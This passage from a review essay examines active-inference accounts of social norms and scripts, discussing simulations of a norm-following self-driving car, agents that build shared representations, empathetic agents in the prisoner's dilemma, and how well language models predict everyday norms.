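The paper's best evidence comes from studies of children. When an adult adds an arbitrary but deliberate movement to an activity, children may protest if someone else later leaves it out, sometimes after seeing it only once. They did not protest if the movement had looked accidental or, in similar studies, about behaviour outside the game. In one study it cites of adults, those who thought that behaviour such as drink-driving was more frequent tended to judge it more acceptable. This is a correlation, so they may equally have assumed that behaviour they found acceptable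 was common.

The account has more difficulty explaining behavior that people firmly expect and firmly disapprove of. A commuter can be sure that passengers will push their way onto the train and still think that they shouldn't. The paper suggests that people learn to separate norms from mere regularities much as they learn to separate robust patterns from accidental ones. But pushing at rush hour is a very robust pattern, so this comparison does not explain why the commuter disapproves of it.

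*A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* lists prediction as one of several explanations of norms, alongside reinforcement learning, shared intentions and psychological mechanisms that evolved specifically for norms. *From regularity to normativity* argues that such specialized mechanisms do not readily explain why children treat arbitrary actions as rules. This argument supports a more general learning process, but that process need not be active inference.

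### Whether conformity requires models of other minds

The philosophers Inês Hipólito and Thomas van Es object to explaining social understanding through models of other minds. Their objection is relevant to the 2019 paper, which defines deontic value by what a typical other person would expect. If the pedestrian at 4 a.m. had to imagine what that person believes, and what that person thinks she believes, she would need a great deal of thought to follow a simple rule.

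The 2019 paper's partial answer is that she needs only a learned connection between the red light and stopping. Similarly, *From regularity to normativity* points out that a newcomer to a restaurant can copy the other customers without working out what anyone believes. It accepts that people sometimes reason about each other's minds, particularly when the situation offers no clues. Constant, Clark and Friston also concede that people may need internal representations to learn a response that later becomes automatic.

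These answers explain behavior at traffic lights better than they explain flirting, where a person has to infer whether a partner is interested and can't find out by copying the other couples in the bar.

### Whose preferences become cues

According to the 2019 paper, repeated action moves cues towards the preferences of the local community. The count model adds one for each action, as in a vote. This greatly understates the influence of the bar's owner, whose single decision to give women free drinks shapes what hundreds of customers see. Customers may then behave as the offer suggests even if few of them would have chosen it.

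Albarracin, de Jager and Hyland (2025) address this inequality in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*. They accept that scripts can help everyone by making communication easier and conflict less likely, but argue that scripts often favour people who already have power by reproducing existing roles and making departures from them seem abnormal. Powerful people can also reduce their own uncertainty while increasing that of others. In the bar, the offer makes the evening more predictable for the owner and for customers who fit its two roles, but someone who fits neither may be less sure how others will react.

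The 2025 paper suggests measuring influence by how far each person's beliefs move as two people come to agree. Suppose the owner begins 90 percent sure that men make the first move in this bar, and a new customer begins 20 percent sure. After some weeks both are 85 percent sure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between final and initial beliefs is 0.01 nats for the owner and 0.98 for the customer, so by this measure the owner had much more influence.

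Albarracin, de Jager and Hyland say that the person whose opinion changes less may have more social power. They also say that a confident leader can draw others towards a belief without coercing them. But the bar owner's opinion might have changed less because the owner knew the bar better, in which case the customer has learned a fact about it. The researchers propose tracking opinions with repeated polls, which would show whose opinions changed but not why. Comparing bars that stop offering free drinks with similar bars that continue would be a better test of whether the offer itself sustains the script.

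## What simulations show about agents that follow or learn conventions

Albarracin and colleagues hoped their model would be useful in "social computing", by which they mainly meant predicting how people respond to scripts from moment to moment. They also proposed simulating how a script spreads as agents respond to deontic cues and to each other, and how it changes after someone breaks it. Other people might punish the violation or adopt it themselves. They wrote little about designing artificial agents in the 2021 paper, so the case for using script models in design needs other support.

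Part of that support comes from the fact that conventions vary from place to place. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, most of them unwritten, covering 15 behaviours in 10 situations. Listing even these norms for every society would take 13,500 entries, and the list would still leave out who is present and what has just happened. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) also found variation within countries, so one entry per country would not be enough.

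If an agent learned conventions from its surroundings, designers would not have to list them. Active inference could also make the agent easier to inspect, because it keeps different kinds of knowledge in different parts of the model. If a robot waiter clears plates too early, an engineer could check whether A makes it misread a resting fork, whether B puts clearing too early in the meal, or whether C gives too much weight to an empty table. Three later simulations test parts of this idea, but none implements the restaurant or flirting script.

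### A car with two traffic rules in conflict

Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulated a self-driving car that may have to move into the right lane to let an emergency vehicle pass. A full line between the lanes means the car should stay where it is, and a siren means it should give way. If the car crosses a full line, other drivers honk.

At each step the car can stay or steer. Steering takes it to a decision point, then across the line and into the right lane. The car cannot directly observe whether there is an emergency, so it infers this from the siren. In its A, the probability of hearing a siren is 0.875 in an emergency and 0.125 otherwise. In its D, the starting probability of an emergency is 0.125.

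The car resolves the conflict through context-dependent preferences, with a separate list in its C for each context. It mildly prefers to end up in the right lane in normal traffic and strongly prefers it in an emergency, while its aversion to honking is the same in both. The siren changes the car's belief about which list applies, and the lists themselves stay the same. The researchers compare this to someone who prefers ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter. They think laws usually work this way too, since a new law rarely changes what people like immediately.

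For example, if the probability of an emergency starts at 0.125, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.50 after one siren or lowers it to 0.02 after one moment of silence. Suppose that reaching the right lane scores 1 point in normal traffic and 7 in an emergency, staying in lane scores 0, and honking subtracts 3. These point values are invented, and the calculation ignores the value of information.

| Line | Siren | Probability of an emergency | Expected value of the right lane | Cost of honking | Score for crossing |
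|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 0.02 | 1.12 | 3 | −1.88 |
| Full | Yes | 0.50 | 4.00 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Dashed | No | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Dashed | Yes | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

The simulated car behaved the same way. Constant, Albarracin and Friston ran it under seven conditions of ten steps each. When the line was full and there was no siren, the car drove to the decision point and stayed there. When there was a siren, it crossed the full line despite the honking. It crossed a dashed line with or without a siren. When the line changed from full to dashed partway through, the car waited for the change unless it heard a siren first.

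The researchers chose the preferences to illustrate this behaviour, so the runs show that the mechanism can express a conflict between norms, but not that a car can learn to resolve one. The simple rule "cross if the line is dashed or a siren sounds" would produce the same choices in all seven conditions. The probabilistic model should do better when a siren is faint or the cues are unreliable, but the simulation did not vary the siren's reliability.

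Constant, Albarracin and Friston suggest that an agent could learn its preferences from how often people behave in a certain way. They give the example of pedestrians, who in their view tend to ignore red lights on empty streets in France and obey them in Germany. An agent that learned this way would adapt to local custom, but a self-driving car in a town where most drivers ignored sirens would learn to ignore them too.

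The paper also makes the larger claim that a "normative module" of this kind could reduce the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human intentions. According to the researchers, the module would keep the system's plans, goals and effects within human norms without limiting its abilities. The simulation gives this little support. The module contains only the norms its designers thought of, although the difficulty of listing norms was a reason for wanting a learning agent. Its preferences are also weighed against one another, so none of them rules out an action. In the example above, the car would cross a full line with no siren if the right lane were worth 4 points in normal traffic. Many worries about misalignment also concern systems that learn goals their designers did not intend, whereas here the designers wrote the goals themselves.

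The module would be more useful after a bad crossing, when an engineer could check whether the car had misinterpreted a sound, expected too many emergencies or given too much weight to the right lane. The model also tracks the car's confidence in its choice, which the researchers suggest displaying to other drivers as a coloured light. But the car had low confidence even when it crossed a dashed line lawfully, because it could not rule out an emergency. Other drivers could easily think a low-confidence light meant the car was about to stop.

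### Groups that form shared representations

The car began with its norms in place, but Nomura and Horii (2026), in *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference*, studied how agents that start out with different experiences might come to share a way of representing the world. They simulated 14 agents in two clusters of seven, with a few agents linking the clusters. Each agent had a memory of abstract items, which were pairs of numbers, and a neural network that represented each item with four other numbers.

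The simulation ran for 5,000 steps, each with four stages:

1. Every agent created six new items. These departed from what its neighbours' representations led it to expect, but still fitted its own model.
2. The agents received items from their neighbours and kept some of them in place of their own.
3. Neighbours compared their representations of the same items. An agent accepted a neighbour's representation if it accounted for the item at least as well as its own. If it did only half as well, the agent accepted it half the time.
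4. Every agent updated its network to account for the items in its memory while staying close to the representations it had settled on with its neighbours.

Creating items makes an agent less like its neighbours, and updating the network makes it more like them again. By steps 1,001 to 2,000, agents in the same cluster represented items more similarly than agents in different clusters did. The overall structure of the two clusters' representations separated only after about step 2,000, and the three agents that linked the clusters never settled into either group. The items themselves became similar within each cluster until about step 1,500, but towards the end individual agents increasingly made and kept items of their own.

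Nomura and Horii also ran a version in which agents neither created items nor took them from neighbours. They scored how far items that were close together in memory also had similar representations. Over five runs of each version, the score stayed at about 0.65 or above in the full version but fell steadily after step 500 in the reduced one. The score compares memories with representations, so it does not measure agreement between agents. Because the reduced version removed both processes at once, it is hard to tell how much creation contributed by itself.

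The update in the fourth stage penalizes representations that depart from the neighbours', so the learning rule already pushes agents towards conformity, even though, as the researchers stress, no variable in the model requires agents to conform. The two groups also match the network that the researchers drew, which stayed fixed throughout.

Nomura and Horii think an outside observer would call the resulting pattern a social norm, but it is not a norm in the sense of a pattern that a group expects and upholds. Nothing in the model is obligatory, and no agent disapproves of or punishes another. Neighbours only keep an unusual item or leave it. The model also has no roles and no order of events, so its closest counterpart in script theory is a weak script.

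### Prediction without concern

People can know exactly what others expect and still not act on it. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separated predicting what a partner will do from caring about the partner's outcomes. Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

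Each agent predicted its partner's next move from earlier rounds and scored its own options with:

G_social = (1 − λ)G_self + λG_other

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to its partner's outcomes. The researchers call this weight empathy, though they do not model shared feelings.

The payoffs determine how large λ has to be. If the partner cooperates with probability p, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting loses p + 1 points on average and gives its partner 4 − p more. The weighted advantage of cooperating is:

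−(1 − λ)(p + 1) + λ(4 − p) = 5λ − p − 1

This is positive when λ is greater than (p + 1)/5. The threshold is 0.2 against a partner who is sure to defect and 0.4 against one who is sure to cooperate. Oddly, an agent with λ at 0.3 has more reason to cooperate with the sure defector than with the sure cooperator, because defecting gains it more points when the partner cooperates. The formula includes concern for the partner's points but not fairness or gratitude.

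When both agents had the same λ, mutual cooperation rose steeply around these values. In the table, agents with learning also updated their beliefs about their partner's character as they played.

| λ of both agents | Mutual cooperation without learning | Mutual cooperation with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

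Learning about the partner helped near the threshold but could not replace concern. Pairs with λ at zero reached essentially no mutual cooperation, whether or not they learned, while pairs with λ at 0.6 cooperated in 95 percent of rounds. However, when an agent with λ at 0.6 met a self-interested one, it kept cooperating and earned 4.99 points less per round. In another test, against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated, because the model gives agents no way to withdraw their concern.

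These agents planned only one step ahead, so the result may not generalize to agents that plan further. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, an agent with λ at 0.3 cooperated in 47 percent of rounds when it planned one step ahead and in 95 percent when it planned two. Judging from the payoffs, even an agent with no concern could do the same. If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, cooperating now and defecting next earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. An agent that made a new two-step plan every round would therefore keep cooperating. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues accept that patient self-interest may explain some of the cooperation that their model attributes to λ. When two of their own agents played each other, they responded only weakly to each other's moves, and planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation near the threshold.

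The flirting script depends on the same distinction, since C has to supply the reason to stop when a partner is reluctant. But the simulated game is much simpler than a script, with no roles, social cues or third parties who might object. It also provides little evidence about active inference in particular, because a separate calculation from the game's payoffs, rather than the preferences in C, determined the actions. The researchers say that any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes should give the same result.

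### What language models know about norms

Designers may not need an explicit script model if large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can predict what people consider appropriate. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested such predictions with 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as crying on a bus. They asked the models to estimate the average rating given by 555 Americans. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any participant did, and three later models came closer than at least 96 percent of participants.

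The comparison favoured the models, because the participants had given their own opinions rather than guessing the average. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), asked 320 people to estimate the average, and the models still did better. But the models made some strange errors. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4.

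The models did much worse on differences between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models' estimates with the survey of 90 societies. The estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did best on behaviours such as kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in these behaviours. Asking in the local language helped only a little. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the answers were close to the models' own estimates for the United States.

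The survey used convenience samples, mostly of students, and companies have since released stronger models, but the results suggest that language models are weakest on local conventions, where designers most need help. Predicting ratings is easier than using a norm. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tested whether language models could use norms to work out which object someone means in tasks such as cleaning and serving, and even the strongest models struggled to do so consistently. An explicit script model would be easier to correct for a particular restaurant or town, but someone would still have to supply its probabilities. None of these studies compared script models with language models on the same task.

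In another approach to modelling norms, Tan Zhi-Xuan and Desmond Ong proposed in 2019 that people infer norms by assuming that everyone in a setting has different desires but is under the same constraints. If several hungry guests all leave a cake alone, a shared rule explains this better than a coincidence of tastes. In 2024, Ninell Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan extended the idea to groups of artificial agents, in which newcomers learned the rules from how others followed or broke them. This separates what people want from what they think they may do, which counting behaviour alone does not. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues instead model agents with something like a language model inside them. Each agent predicts what a person like itself would do in its situation, and acts accordingly. On their account, behaviour is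 normative when a widely shared convention of approval and disapproval supports it, so sanctions are part of the definition. They see a close parallel with active inference, where agents also act to fulfil their predictions, but their agents need no preferences written in advance. The disadvantage for designers is that most everyday norms would be spread across the weights of a neural network, where they are much harder to find and change than an entry in C.
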